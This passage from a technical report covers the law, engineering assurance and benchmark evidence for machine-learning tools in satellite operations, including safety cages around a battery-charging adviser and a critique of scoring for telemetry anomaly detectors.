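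Cybersecurity law applies more directly to European control centres. The NIS2 Directive (2022/2555) lists operators of ground infrastructure that supports space-based services among its critical sectors. It generally applies to medium-sized and larger organisations, roughly those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover and assets. NIS2 also covers public communications networks, but as digital infrastructure. The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by October 2024.

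An operator must manage risks to its networks and information systems, including risks from suppliers, and its management must approve and oversee the measures. The operator must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. For the largest operators, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

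An AI tool in the control centre is part of the information systems that NIS2 requires the operator to protect, although the directive does not mention AI advice. Tampering with the tool's training data or with the telemetry it reads would be a security matter. NIS2 applies less clearly to a wrong recommendation from a tool that has not been tampered with. The operator might have to report it if it led to a serious loss of service, but the directive does not require anyone to check in advance that the recommendations are sound.

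The proposed EU Space Act would add rules on safety, resilience and sustainability, but it is not yet law. The Commission published the proposal in June 2025, and most of its rules would apply from 2030. The European Parliament's industry committee backed the plans in November 2026 and wanted the measures brought within the scope of NIS2 (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back EU 'Space Act' as orbital congestion doubles in three years*, 2026). Member states remain a serious obstacle, and on 8 December SatNews reported that they had rejected another draft (*EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act*, 2026).

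### ESA's separate position

ESA was created by a convention between its member states and is separate from the EU. The convention gives it immunity from national courts and from enforcement, with limited exceptions, so a national regulator cannot simply fine ESA's control centre in Germany under the AI Act or NIS2. ESA's staff must follow its internal rules, and its suppliers are bound by their contracts, which usually include ECSS standards. A European company that sells ESA a monitoring tool has no such immunity and must follow EU law as well as the contract. When ESA operates satellites for an EU programme, its agreement with the EU can add duties.

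### Who answers for damage

Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. They must authorise and continuously supervise those companies. Article VII makes a state liable for damage that an object causes to another state or its people if the state launched the object, had it launched, or had its territory or facilities used for the launch. One satellite can therefore have several "launching states".

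Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state is liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if nobody was at fault. It is liable for damage to another state's spacecraft in orbit only if the damage was due to its own fault or that of people for whom it is responsible. ESA has accepted the convention by a formal declaration. A claimant must first seek compensation from ESA, and can claim it from the member states that are parties to the convention if ESA has not paid within six months.

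AI advice does not affect liability for damage on the ground. If a satellite crashes on a house after a bad recommendation, the launching state owes compensation just as it would after a human error or a broken valve. The advice could matter a great deal for damage in orbit, because liability there depends on fault, which the convention does not define, and the convention has no provision on software. An AI tool is not a person and cannot be at fault, so a claimant would have to show fault in what people did, such as buying an untested tool, ignoring its known errors, or approving a manoeuvre without the usual checks. An operator that overruled a correct warning would also have to explain why.

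There is little precedent. When the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided in 2009, neither the United States nor Russia brought a claim under the convention.

### A manoeuvre on AI advice

Suppose a company with 80 employees operates Earth-observation satellites. It buys an AI tool that reads collision warnings and recommends what to do, and an engineer approves each manoeuvre. One night the tool recommends a burn that avoids a piece of debris but moves the satellite into the path of a Japanese spacecraft. The engineer approves it without checking the new orbit against other satellites, and the two spacecraft collide.

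If the company is American and holds an FCC licence under Part 25, it has certified that it would assess and reduce collision risks. The FCC could ask whether approving the burn without that check met this commitment. The company also needs its Commerce Department imaging licence, which has no conditions about AI advice. M-25-21 does not apply because the company is not working for an agency. Any claim the Japanese owner brings directly against the company would depend on ordinary negligence law.

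If the company is French, it needs an authorisation under France's 2008 Space Operations Act, whose technical regulations include duties on collision avoidance. The company is large enough to fall under NIS2, so it must secure the tool and the data that feed it. The AI Act requires the company to make sure the engineer understands the tool, but Earth observation is not on the Act's high-risk list. The EU Space Act does not impose any duties yet.

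Japan could claim compensation from the United States or France under the Liability Convention, but would have to prove fault. If the French satellite had launched from Florida, the United States would also be a launching state. France's 2008 act would allow it to recover at least part of any payment from the company.

The company might then try to recover the loss from the tool's supplier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, would not help, because it compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The Commission also withdrew a separate AI liability proposal in 2025. Whether the supplier pays for the lost satellite would therefore depend mainly on the supply contract.

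## How should a machine-learning function be built, tested and contained?

A contract for an AI tool has to state what the supplier must build and how the buyer will test it. The ECSS machine learning handbook gives the most detailed guidance for European space projects. According to ECSS, an Airbus-led group wrote it, with members from ESA, the French and German space agencies and three other companies. The handbook's process starts with the conditions in which the tool will work, then moves through data, training and model tests, and ends with tests of the whole system.

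To see how the steps fit together, suppose a satellite in low orbit charges its battery in sunlight and drains it in Earth's shadow, or eclipse. Controllers set a charging limit, the voltage per cell at which charging stops. A higher limit stores more energy but ages the battery faster, and too high a limit can damage it. If the limit is too low, the satellite may run out of power in eclipse. Once a week, a machine-learning tool on the ground reads the battery telemetry and recommends a limit, and an engineer decides whether to send it. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

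### The operating domain

The team first writes down the operational design domain, the conditions in which the tool is supposed to work. ECSS takes the term from aviation. The domain gives a range for each measured quantity and a list of permitted values for each categorical one, such as the spacecraft's mode. For the charging adviser, it might include battery temperatures from 5 to 30 °C, eclipses of up to 36 minutes, normal mode and a battery with no failed cells.

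The team uses this description at every later step to decide which data to collect, which conditions to test and, once the tool is in service, when controllers should ignore its advice. But ranges alone can leave gaps. For example, a low battery temperature and a high charging current may each be within range even though the satellite has never had both at once.

### Qualifying the data

ECSS advises teams to assess the data before they choose a model, because the type and amount of data can rule out some models. An ESA technical note suggests ending this step with a formal Data Readiness Review. For telemetry, engineers check the time stamps, look for gaps and decide how to fill them. They also trace where each value came from and how it was processed.

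A satellite that has not launched has no flight data, so its team has to get data from simulations or laboratory tests. The best simulators run the actual flight software and model the satellite's equipment and surroundings. ECSS expects their output to differ very little from real telemetry but admits that the difference is hard to quantify. A simulated battery that ages more slowly than the real one would bias every recommendation the charging adviser makes.

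The team then divides the data into three sets. It fits the model to the training set, uses the validation set to compare models and adjust settings, and keeps the test set for a single final evaluation. ECSS mentions splits such as 80-10-10 per cent for fewer than 10,000 samples and 98-1-1 for more than a million.

Those percentages can mislead a team looking for rare faults. The ESA mission with 31 marked anomalies had a lot of telemetry, but a random 1% of it would probably contain none of them. The team should therefore count faults as well as samples when dividing the data.

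Randomly dividing telemetry into training and test sets causes another problem. A battery's voltage at 10:00 is almost the same as at 10:01, so if one reading is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model is tested on data nearly identical to its training data. This leakage inflates test scores. The remedy is to split the data by time, for example by training on the first three years and testing on the fourth. ECSS also warns against putting artificially altered copies of the data in the test set.

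### Training and choosing a model

ECSS recommends starting with the simplest model that could meet the need, and considering solutions without machine learning. For the charging limit, a table of values for each season might be enough. A more complicated model has to perform enough better to justify being harder to understand and check.

The team can estimate how much the model could still improve by comparing it with experts or existing software on the same test cases. If battery engineers would choose nearly the same limits as the model from the same telemetry, a larger model is unlikely to help much.

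Training involves randomness, so test results apply only to the trained version of the model that was tested. The team needs to keep that version, the data split and the exact software used, so that it can investigate a bad recommendation later.

### What counts as good enough

Developers often summarise a detector's performance with the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of alerts that are real faults, with recall, the share of real faults that the detector finds:

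F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As a rule of thumb, ECSS counts an F1 score above 0.9 as very good and advises discarding models below 0.8, but it adds that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application. A detector with 99% precision and 83% recall scores about 0.90, as does one with 83% precision and 99% recall. The first misses 17 of every 100 faults, while the second misses one but raises more false alarms. This difference matters if a missed fault could end the mission.

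ECSS therefore recommends defining acceptable performance only when the mission requirements are available. Suppose the mission can accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a dangerous charging limit reaches the satellite. The adviser makes about 50 recommendations a year, and other checks stop 95% of the dangerous ones. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are dangerous, the expected number that get through each year is 50 × *p* × 0.05. For this to be at most 0.001, *p* must be at most 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

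Showing such a low rate with 95% confidence from tests alone would require the adviser to handle about 7,500 independent cases without a dangerous recommendation. At one recommendation a week, that would take about 150 years. The team can use simulated cases, strengthen the other checks or ask the mission to accept more risk. ECSS allows a project to meet a requirement at system level if the model cannot meet it alone, but the project then needs evidence that the other checks stop 95 in 100 dangerous recommendations.

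### Testing the model and the system

An average score can hide poor performance in the conditions that matter most, so ECSS suggests testing selected slices of the data separately. The charging adviser might do well over the whole year and badly in the three weeks with the longest eclipses. If the test set has too few such weeks, the team should collect more.

Other tests check how the function handles difficult inputs. Engineers can add realistic sensor noise or use data from outside the operating domain, such as telemetry from a battery with a failed cell. They can also search for small changes to the input that produce a wrong answer, as an attacker might.

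Simulation can help with rare failures, but random trials are inefficient. A team would need about 100,000 runs to see a 1 in 10,000 failure ten times. Subset simulation reaches rare failures in stages. To study battery depletion, for example, the team runs 1,000 random cases, keeps the 100 that leave the battery emptiest, generates new cases similar to those, and repeats. Each stage narrows the cases to the worst tenth, so four stages reach 1 in 10,000 with roughly 4,000 runs. Researchers are still working out how to use this method to choose enough test cases for machine learning. The method also depends on the simulator being realistic in extreme conditions, where engineers usually have the least data to check it.

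For system testing, ECSS proposes treating the model as a black box and examining how it interacts with everything around it. For the charging adviser, that means the telemetry archive, the screen that displays the recommendation, the engineer and the software that prepares the command. If the model were given week-old battery data, its recommendation could be right for that data, but the system would still have failed, even if the model had passed every test.

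### A failure table for the adviser

For the failure table, or FMEA, ECSS asks engineers to consider each type of failure for every module. The function may not run, may give a wrong result or may run at the wrong time. Inputs and outputs may have the wrong amount of data, the wrong data type, or a value that is incorrect or outside the specified range.

| Failure type | Example in the charging adviser | Effect in the control centre | Possible effect on the satellite |
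|---|---|---|---|
| Not performed | The program stops before the long eclipses begin | Controllers keep the old limit | Too little energy in eclipse |
| Performed wrongly | It recommends 3.80 volts when the satellite needs 3.95 | The engineer receives a plausible but wrong value | Too little energy in eclipse |
| Wrong timing | The right limit appears after the last suitable pass | Controllers cannot send it in time | Too little energy in eclipse |
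| Too little input | Half the week's telemetry is missing | The estimate depends on unrepresentative hours | A limit that is too high or too low |
| Incorrect input value | A temperature sensor drifts by 6 °C | The reading still looks normal | Faster ageing or too little energy |
| Output out of range | The program gives 41.0 volts instead of 4.10 | The engineer or a simple check rejects it | None if someone or something catches it |
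| Wrong data type | The program misreads a 32-bit number as 16-bit | The calculation uses meaningless values | Unpredictable if the result looks plausible |

Running out of power could end the mission. That is a severity level 2 outcome, and ECSS calls for teams to consider mitigation for outcomes at least that severe. The table also shows that missing or late advice can do as much harm as wrong advice, which accuracy tests would not reveal.

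The table is weakest in its "performed wrongly" row, which for a learned model covers an unknown number of errors in unknown conditions. FMECA, an extended version of the analysis, adds the probability of each failure, but the team struggled to establish that probability for this row by testing.

### How a safety cage works

Since testing cannot find all these errors, the team also builds a safety cage around the model to keep the ones it misses from causing harm. ECSS bases its definition of a safety cage largely on SMOF, a framework for designing safety monitors, which its developers demonstrated on a robot.

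The central term is the safety invariant, a condition that keeps the system out of danger as long as it holds. For the satellite, the invariant could be that the battery has at least 200 watt-hours left at the end of every eclipse. Below that level, the team cannot be sure the satellite would survive a fault. The cage treats such a state as a "catastrophic state", whatever severity level the project has given it.

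ECSS shows "warning states" in a diagram without defining them. They appear to be states that still satisfy the invariant but are close to breaking it, such as 200 to 240 watt-hours. The cage has to intervene in these states, because it may be too late once the invariant has failed.

Each safety rule combines a condition with a scripted response, and the response can take two forms:

- **Inhibition** prevents a change. If the recommended limit would leave only 210 watt-hours after the next eclipse, the cage withholds it and the current limit stays in place.
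- **Action** forces a change. If telemetry shows that the battery has already fallen to 210 watt-hours, the response is to raise the limit to a pre-tested value.

A cage on the ground can carry out the inhibition by itself, but for the action a person must still approve the command and wait for a pass. ECSS requires an intervention to have "sufficient means and cadence", so the warning range must be wide enough to cover that delay. If the battery could fall from 240 to below 200 watt-hours between passes, the ground cage would be too slow and the satellite would need protection on board.

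### The cage around the charging adviser

Suppose the battery holds 600 watt-hours when charged to 4.10 volts per cell, and each eclipse uses 180 watt-hours. The team builds a cage from five of the parts ECSS describes.

| Part of the cage | What it checks | An error it stops | An error that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule gate | The limit is between 3.80 and 4.15 volts | A limit of 4.35 volts | 3.80 volts just before the longest eclipses |
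| Physics-based reference | An energy calculation predicts at least 240 watt-hours after the longest eclipse | 3.80 volts, which would leave 210 | A low limit when the calculation overestimates the battery's capacity |
| Input distribution check | The week's telemetry resembles the training data, including combinations of values | Advice based on telemetry from a battery with a failed cell | A wrong recommendation from familiar-looking data |
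| Vote | The limit is within 0.1 volts of the value from the physics calculation or from the manufacturer's table | 4.10 volts when the other two give about 3.93 | An error that all three methods share |
| Engineer with a veto | The limit suits next week's plans | A low limit before a power-hungry observing campaign | Anything the engineer does not know or does not check |

A vote also needs a rule for disagreements. ECSS proposes a referee function that gives some voters priority in some circumstances. In its example of a Moon landing, the conventional system gains voting power over the learned model as the lander approaches the surface. The charging adviser's referee could give priority to the physics calculation during the long eclipses.

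Some errors get past all five parts. Suppose the battery has aged and now holds only 500 watt-hours at 4.10 volts, but nobody has updated the calculation. The adviser recommends 3.85 volts, which charges the battery to about 73% of that capacity. The calculation predicts 438 watt-hours before the eclipse and 258 after it, so the recommendation passes the limit. The true figures are 365 and 185, which breaks the invariant. The recommended voltage is also within the gate's range and close to the other two votes, and if the battery aged gradually, the telemetry may look familiar. The engineer therefore receives a recommendation that has passed four checks. Occasionally measuring the battery's real capacity would help more than adding a sixth check that uses the old figure.

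The cage can also miss slow damage. A limit that is 0.08 volts too high does little harm in one week, but the battery may wear out early if the adviser makes the same error for years. A cage that only checks outputs also can't detect when the adviser produces nothing, so the system needs a separate alarm for a missing recommendation.

Making every check stricter is not a good solution, because if the adviser's limit had to match the physics calculation exactly, the team could just use the calculation. ECSS therefore advises against a cage that is too tight or too loose, but the right setting depends on how much each kind of error would harm the mission.

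The cage can also cause failures. SOHO's roll detector was a simple protective device, but its incorrect gain setting started the sequence of events that nearly led to the loss of the spacecraft. ECSS recommends checking whether a cage introduces new failure modes, and whether switching to the fallback could take the system through other unsafe states. For category B applications, it suggests limiting the hardware that the cage and the model share. It also recommends by default that cages for anomaly detection and command applications run synchronously with the model. For the charging adviser, this means the engineer sees a recommendation only after the cage has finished its checks.

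### "Do not mitigate ML with more ML"

A team could try to catch the adviser's errors with a second neural network. If each network made a dangerous error in 1 case in 10, and the errors were independent, both would fail in only 1 case in 100. But networks trained on the same telemetry can fail on the same cases, so the joint failure rate would probably be higher. The team would need many rare cases to measure it.

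ECSS also prefers conventional parts in the cage because they are easier to qualify and less likely to introduce new failure modes. Developers often use a learned model to check whether input data are familiar, which goes against this preference and gives the check the same weakness as the model it guards. Simple ranges and statistical distances are easier to verify, though they may miss subtler changes.

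The advice should not rule out a second model, which may well find errors that simple rules miss. ECSS itself lists another machine-learning algorithm as an option for its Moon lander, though it adds that a classical one might be preferable. The danger is that a project will count the second model as its protection and relax the other checks.

### Methods with mathematical guarantees

The cage limits the harm from a bad recommendation, but it does not show how the model behaves in untested cases. Formal verification and conformal prediction can each provide part of that evidence. An ESA project with the Polish company KP Labs and Airbus Defence and Space is developing a framework for verifying and validating machine learning in space. Its three use cases are anomaly detection in satellite telemetry, Earth observation and camera-based navigation. The partners hope their work will help extend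 the ECSS handbook and lead to an industry-wide standard.

The project began on 11 April 2025. ESA lists two presentations on the telemetry case, one in April 2026 on formal verification and conformal prediction and one in May 2026 on small satellites. The team does not appear to have published results yet, so it is too early to judge how well either method worked on its telemetry.

#### Formal verification

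Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model has a stated property for every input in a chosen region, including all the inputs that nobody tested. Take a network so small that it amounts to one formula, where *T* is the battery temperature in °C:

limit = 4.10 − 0.01 × max(0, *T* − 20)

For temperatures from 15 to 30 °C, the "max" term lies between 0 and 10, so the recommended limit lies between 4.00 and 4.10 volts. If the safe range is 3.80 to 4.15 volts, this proves that the recommended limit is safe at all of these temperatures.

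The "max" operation is a ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged. If we know which ReLUs output zero, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic. But 20 ReLUs can have about a million combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, and 300 can have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verification programs rule out most combinations without examining each one, but they can still fail on large networks.

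Another common property is local robustness, which means that small changes in the input do not change the answer. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used the verification program Marabou on a satellite fault detector. They could prove local robustness for the detector's small ReLU networks, but not for the complete algorithm. A claim about the whole system would therefore need other evidence.

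A proof also assumes that the chosen region includes the inputs the tool will actually receive, that the network in the proof matches the one in service, and that the property proved is the one that matters. For example, a network that always recommends 4.10 volts is perfectly robust but useless as an adviser. For now, ECSS recommends using formal methods with care and confirming the conclusions by sampling. It also suggests that each project compare formal methods with building a cage, rather than assume that formal methods are easier.

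#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides a statistical guarantee of how often a model's predicted range or set of answers will contain the correct one. It can work with almost any model because it needs only the model's outputs. In anomaly detection, it can set an alarm threshold with a known limit on false alarms.

Suppose a detector gives each orbit a score, with higher scores for stranger telemetry. The team scores 999 healthy orbits that it did not use for training and sets the alarm threshold at the 990th score, counting from the lowest. A new healthy orbit is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th in the combined list, and only the top ten places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. At that rate, a satellite that completes 15 orbits a day would have about one false alarm a week. In general, for *n* healthy orbits and an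 accepted false alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The argument depends on the orbits being exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. This is often untrue of telemetry. Batteries age and seasons change, so next month's healthy orbits may not resemble last year's. The false alarm rate could then rise well above 1% without any fault in the satellite.

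The guarantee also holds only on average. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), which deals with a space launcher, discusses this limitation. Suppose a tenth of the satellite's orbits fall in a season of long eclipses. The false alarm rate could be 8.2% in that season and 0.2% the rest of the year, and the average would still be 1%. Controllers would get the most false alarms when they most needed to trust the detector. A team can reduce the problem by setting a separate threshold for each season, if it has enough healthy orbits from each.

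The method also does not guarantee that the detector will find faults. A detector that gave random scores would keep its false alarm rate at 1% but would detect only about 1% of faulty orbits. The team has to measure missed faults separately, using real or simulated examples.

Researchers have begun to apply the method to spacecraft components. *Satellite reaction wheels fault detection based on normalized conformal prediction intervals* (2026) uses it to look for abnormal friction in reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a satellite. Normalized intervals can be wider where prediction is harder, which may reduce false alarms there, but they still require comparable data.

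### The planned standard

ECSS plans to follow the handbook with a standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, on machine-learning software engineering, verification and validation. In October 2025, ECSS still listed it as a new document "in production or planned" (ECSS, 2025), and no public draft appears to have followed. The handbook's public review ran until 6 October 2023 (ECSS, 2023) and produced 180 comments, and ECSS published the handbook 13 months later. A standard could easily take as long, because its wording has contractual consequences. ECSS is also reorganising its standards as "Issue D", so the document may appear under a different number.

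A supplier can now follow most of the handbook, skip the failure table and still meet its contract, unless the customer has turned the advice into requirements. Once a contract cited the new standard, the supplier would have to show that it met each requirement or agree an exception. Projects could still adapt the requirements, as ECSS (2025) allows for ordinary software, but they would have to do so openly and from a common starting point.

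A standard could also settle how much evidence each criticality category needs. In *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain*, Petrucci (2025), who works at the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, proposes basic testing and documentation for category C, data checks and independent verification of the model for category B, and formal verification, redundancy and continuous monitoring for category A. But Petrucci puts mission-critical failures in category A, whereas the ECSS table puts a function in category B if its failure would lose the mission and nothing protects against that failure. A supplier and a customer could therefore agree on "category B evidence" for the charging adviser and mean different things by it.

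Some of the handbook's advice will be hard to turn into requirements. An auditor can confirm that a team kept its test data separate or completed an FMEA, but can check "neither too tight nor too loose" only after the project has put numbers on it, such as 240 watt-hours at the end of an eclipse. A standard could require every project to set and justify such numbers, but the engineers who know the satellite would still have to choose them.

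## What do benchmark results show about telemetry anomaly detectors?

Published test scores are usually the first evidence a mission team can get about an anomaly detector. Most come from benchmarks, which are sets of archived telemetry in which experts have marked the unusual events, so that researchers can compare detectors on the same data. The best recent scores on ESA's benchmark are high, but a method that does very well on one spacecraft can fail on another, and some of the highest scores cover only six parameters.

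### Two families of detector

Many detectors predict what the telemetry should look like and score the error. The best known is Telemanom, which Hundman and other NASA engineers published in 2018. By default, it uses the last 250 readings to forecast a parameter's next 10. The anomaly score is the average difference between the forecast and what the spacecraft sent.

Other detectors in this family reconstruct the signal instead. The model compresses a stretch of telemetry into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. Because it has learned mostly from normal telemetry, it rebuilds normal stretches well and unfamiliar ones badly. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, used a model of this kind for one ESA mission. It takes 64 time steps at once and scores the mean squared error:

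score = sum of (actual − rebuilt)² / number of readings

Suppose a sensor reads 20, 21, 21 and 26 °C and the model rebuilds 20, 21, 21 and 22 °C. Only the last reading differs, by 4 degrees, so the score is 16/4 = 4.

Whether 4 is high enough for a flag depends on a threshold. Alcarria and colleagues first find the level *u* that only 2% of the scores from the training month exceed. They then fit a curve to those highest scores to estimate the level that only 1% should exceed. In the simplest case the formula is

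threshold = *u* + σ × ln(0.02 / 0.01)

where σ is the average amount by which the high scores exceed *u*. If *u* is 3 and σ is 1, the threshold is about 3.7, and a score of 4 raises a flag. The program retrains every month but moves the threshold by at most 5% each time. The 1% is a target, and the true false alarm rate may be higher.

Detectors in the second family measure how far new readings are from past behaviour. They treat the readings at one moment as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. For another ESA mission, Alcarria and colleagues sorted past points into clusters that represent the satellite's usual operating states. A new point's score depends 30% on its distance from the nearest cluster centre and 70% on how isolated it is compared with its neighbours. This can reveal unusual combinations of individually normal values, such as a cold battery with a high charging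 current.

Both families measure only how unusual the telemetry is, so they detect novelties, which are not necessarily anomalies. Other detectors learn from labeled examples of past anomalies, but most missions have few such examples.

### The NASA data and its critics

Hundman and colleagues released Telemanom with telemetry from the soil moisture satellite SMAP and the Mars rover Curiosity. This telemetry, which has 82 parameters and 105 marked anomalies, was the field's standard test data for several years.

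Researchers now have several objections to the NASA data. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, in *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection*, note that nearly 9% of its readings are anomalous, against about 1% in ESA's data. Following a critique by Wu and Keogh, they also describe many of the anomalies as trivial and some labels as inconsistent. The recordings of different parameters are not synchronised, so researchers cannot use them to test whether a detector notices when two parameters disagree. Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues (2024), in *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry*, report a consensus that researchers should stop using the NASA data to compare detectors.

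### Counting readings or counting events

Point-wise scoring, which treats every reading as a separate test, can also make a detector look better than it is. If an archive has one anomaly lasting 900 readings and nine lasting 10 readings each, a detector that finds only the long one misses nine of the ten anomalies. Its point-wise recall is still 91%, because it found 900 of the 990 anomalous readings.

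A popular variant called point-adjust is even more lenient. It counts every reading in an anomaly as correctly flagged if the detector flags at least one of them. For example, a program might flag 1% of 100,000 readings at random, where 900 of the readings form a single anomaly. It would almost certainly flag at least one reading in the anomaly, along with about 991 normal readings. Point-adjust scoring would give it 100% recall and 48% precision, although only about 1 in 100 of its flags would be right.

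Event-wise scoring counts each anomaly once, whatever its length:

- **Event-wise recall** is the share of marked events that the detector overlaps with at least one flag.
- **Event-wise precision** is the share of detections that overlap a marked event, where the scorer counts repeated detections of one event as a single success.

Hundman and colleagues scored Telemanom in this way. It has a loophole, because a detector that flags every reading produces one endless detection that overlaps every event and therefore gets perfect marks. The ESA benchmark closes it with a correction:

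corrected precision = event-wise precision × (1 − share of normal time flagged)

A detector that flags everything now scores zero.

### What ESA's engineers asked for

Spacecraft operations engineers and machine-learning specialists worked together for more than a year to build the ESA benchmark. *The Making of the European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection* (Kotowski, Haskamp et al., 2025) describes how they labelled the data. They began with the anomalies in ESA's reports, then ran detection programs to look for more. Most of what the programs found were planned operations, but a few were real anomalies missing from the reports, which surprised the engineers. These were usually subtle and of little practical importance, but the team labelled them anyway, so a detector can earn credit for finding an anomaly that nobody would have acted on.

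When one cause produced a series of short disturbances, the team gave them all the same event number. It also limited each labelled period to two weeks, because an alarm can fall within a very long event by chance.

The dataset covers three missions, with 224 parameters, 2.3 billion readings and 157 anomalies. The team left Mission 3 out of the benchmark because it had many gaps and only eight anomalies, all easy to find. Mission 1 has 118 anomalies and 78 rare nominal events, while Mission 2 has 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events. The benchmark trains detectors on the first half of each mission's data and tests them on the second half.

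The engineers ranked what they wanted from a detector:

1. It should raise few false alarms and still find the anomalies.
2. It should identify the affected subsystems and then the affected parameters.
3. It should raise one alarm per anomaly, without repeats.
4. It should find the start time accurately.
5. It should mark the full duration.

Researchers compare two detectors on a lower-ranked criterion only if they tie on a higher-ranked one. The engineers ranked false alarms first because existing systems raise too many, which wastes time and discourages people from using them. They cared much less about whether the flagged period exactly matched the anomaly, since any flag during an anomaly is enough to start an investigation.

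For the first item, the benchmark uses the F0.5 score, which gives precision more weight than recall:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A detector with a precision of 0.999 and a recall of 0.424 scores 0.786. With the two figures swapped, it scores 0.479. The ranking therefore favours a detector that misses more than half of all events over one that finds nearly all of them but raises many false alarms. This preference makes sense if other protection catches the missed events, but not if the detector is the only means of catching a mission-ending fault.

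### The first ESA results

Kotowski and colleagues tested eight algorithms, including an adapted Telemanom, a reconstruction model and a simple rule that resembles a limit check. They ran each on all monitored parameters (58 for Mission 1 and 47 for Mission 2) and on a small subset. These were the best results:

| Test data | Best method | Corrected precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
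| Mission 1, 6 parameters | Telemanom with pruning | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
| Mission 1, all parameters | Telemanom with pruning | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |
| Mission 2, 11 parameters | Windowed isolation forest | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 |
| Mission 2, all parameters | Principal components classifier | 0.064 | 0.997 | 0.079 |

An isolation forest splits the data at random and looks for readings that only a few splits separate from the rest. The principal components classifier looks for readings that break the usual correlations between parameters. Both are much simpler than Telemanom's neural network. (The 2024 preprint has a different winner on Mission 2's full set.)

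The scores fall sharply on the full parameter sets, mainly because each extra parameter adds another chance of a false alarm. If each parameter independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, six parameters would produce at least one on 6% of days, and 58 parameters on 44% of days. Links between parameters make this worse, since a false detection in one often spreads to others.

Pruning removes detections with small forecast errors. On Mission 1's subset, it raised Telemanom's precision from 0.148 to 0.999, but recall fell from 0.894 to the point where the detector missed more than half the events. Kotowski and colleagues had set the pruning level by hand, lowering it from the original 0.05 to 0.007 to suit the ESA data. A team that buys such a detector therefore relies on that setting as well as on the neural network.

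These figures count rare nominal events as correct detections, because none of the algorithms could tell them from anomalies. Recall on Mission 2 is therefore almost meaningless as a measure of safety, because a detector could miss every anomaly in the mission and still have a recall of 95%. Kotowski and colleagues found that no algorithm accurately identified all nine real anomalies in the test half.

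Kotowski and colleagues also scored detectors on anomalies alone for Mission 1, where pruned Telemanom reached 0.968. This score is encouraging, but it ignores alarms on rare nominal events, which controllers would still have to check. Overall, they concluded that widely used algorithms are "not yet suitable for effective deployment".

### Better scores in 2026

In *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026) replaced Telemanom's forecasting network with a newer one and scored 0.927 on Mission 1's six parameters, compared with the original 0.786. The comparison is not exact because their scoring allows some tolerance in timing. The new detector had 99.8% precision and 72.3% recall, so it still missed more than a quarter of events. A network they trained to classify telemetry directly scored only 0.724.

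Alcarria and colleagues made more progress on the full sets, without using any labels. They scored 0.700 on Mission 1 and 0.698 on Mission 2, where the first benchmark's best scores were below 0.1. This is less impressive for a new satellite because they chose a different family of detector for each mission after analysing the whole mission, including the months they then tested on. The Mission 2 detector also flagged about 20% of normal time, or nearly five hours a day. The correction lowers precision by only a fifth for these false alarms, so a detector that controllers would probably find exhausting can still get a respectable score.

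ESA also ran an open competition on the data-science site Kaggle, with a hidden test set based on Mission 1. A public ranking showed entrants' scores on 35% of the test set during the contest, and the organisers kept the other 65% for the final ranking. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry that led the public ranking with 0.931 and came third in the final one with 0.853. Detections of rare nominal events again counted as correct.

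The scores of their other versions varied much more. One fell from 0.587 on the public part to 0.243 on the private part, and another rose from 0.856 to 0.900. The latter would have beaten their entry, but they could not have known this during the contest. All these figures come from one spacecraft, so small changes in the test period can reorder the methods.

Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, compared five more methods. The best one on Mission 1's full set scored 0.781, but it scored only 0.172 on Mission 2's. These results need caution because the researchers used event-wise precision without the correction, and their tables give identical figures for one method on two different missions. They also report 90% accuracy for a detector that found about 1% of events, although their formula for accuracy would give about 1%. They probably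 calculated the 90% from individual readings, nearly all of which are normal.

### A benchmark for small satellites

Ruszczak and colleagues built the OPSSAT-AD benchmark from the telemetry of OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite that flew from December 2019 to May 2024. It has 2,123 short segments from nine parameters, three from magnetometers and six from light sensors. Engineers labelled 434 of the segments (20%) as anomalous and the rest as normal. The detector classifies each segment as a whole and does not have to find where an anomaly begins.

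Ruszczak and colleagues tested 30 algorithms. The best algorithm trained with labels was a neural network, with a precision of 0.963 and a recall of 0.929. Across 529 test segments, it raised four false alarms and missed eight of the 113 anomalies. The most precise useful detector trained without labels had a precision of 0.985 but a recall of only 0.575.

Randomly splitting the segments between training and test sets may have inflated these results through leakage. The engineers also picked the segments they found most interesting, so the data do not represent routine operations.

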